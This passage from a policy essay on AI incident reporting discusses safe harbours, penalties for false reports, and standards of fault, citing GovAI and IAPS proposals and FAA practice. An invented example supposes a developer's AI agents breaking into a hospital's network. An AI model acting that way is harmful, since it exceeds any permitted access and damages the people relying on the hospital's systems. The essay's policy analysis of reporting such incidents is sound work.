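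*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* looked at nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It found that few systems are designed both to teach lessons and to hold people accountable, because the two goals require different designs. It suggests building separate systems. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and by one estimate, 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife reach its reporting systems. That figure is encouraging, but nobody is blamed for these collisions, whereas AI companies have more to lose from a report. So few companies build frontier models that removing a company's name might not hide its identity.

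Candour also requires evidence that somebody can check. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends that governments:

- require reports of near misses, and of incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events;
- specify which data developers must preserve, and make it easier to identify whose agent was responsible;
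- pilot safe harbours, which protect developers from some penalties if they report early and candidly;
- make developers plan and complete repairs, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

In the Hugging Face case, such rules could have required OpenAI to keep the old server's data and let investigators examine its safeguards.

### Immunity for the incident, liability for the report

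A government can excuse a company for an incident and still punish it for lying about the incident. US law already does something similar with witnesses. When a federal court orders an immunised witness to testify, prosecutors can't use the testimony against that witness, except in a case for perjury or false statements. Similarly, an FAA programme for airline employees accepts reports of honest mistakes but excludes intentional falsification.

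An invented example shows how the two rules support each other. Suppose M's agents break into a hospital's network. The fine for the break-in is $10 million, and lawsuits and lost business will cost another $5 million once the facts are known. If the developer files a false report, there is a 30% chance that the truth will come out. The developer would then pay $15 million plus a penalty for the false report.

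Without a safe harbour, an honest report costs $15 million. At a 30% chance of discovery, the penalty for a false report must exceed $35 million to make lying more expensive on average, since 0.3 × (15 + 35) = 15. If a safe harbour removes the fine for honest reporters, honesty costs $5 million and a penalty of about $1.7 million is enough. But if the chance of discovery is only 10%, the penalty must exceed $35 million even with the safe harbour. A safe harbour therefore works much better alongside preserved records and independent investigations.

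A safe harbour shouldn't stop the hospital from suing, and it shouldn't cover a developer that ran a test it knew to be dangerous. But every exclusion gives the company more reason to keep quiet, and investigators most need to understand the worst incidents. One compromise is to bar regulators from using the report itself as evidence for a fine, while letting them prove the same facts from other sources.

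The penalty for a false report also needs a standard of fault. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the US policy institute IAPS, proposes safe harbours and suggests sanctions for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting. Punishing negligence in the first notice would encourage companies to delay reporting until they were certain. A better rule would punish only reckless or deliberate falsehoods in that notice and apply the negligence standard to the full report, once the company has had time to check its records. A developer would keep its immunity for an honest mistake if it corrected the mistake promptly, but not if it found the mistake and left it in place.
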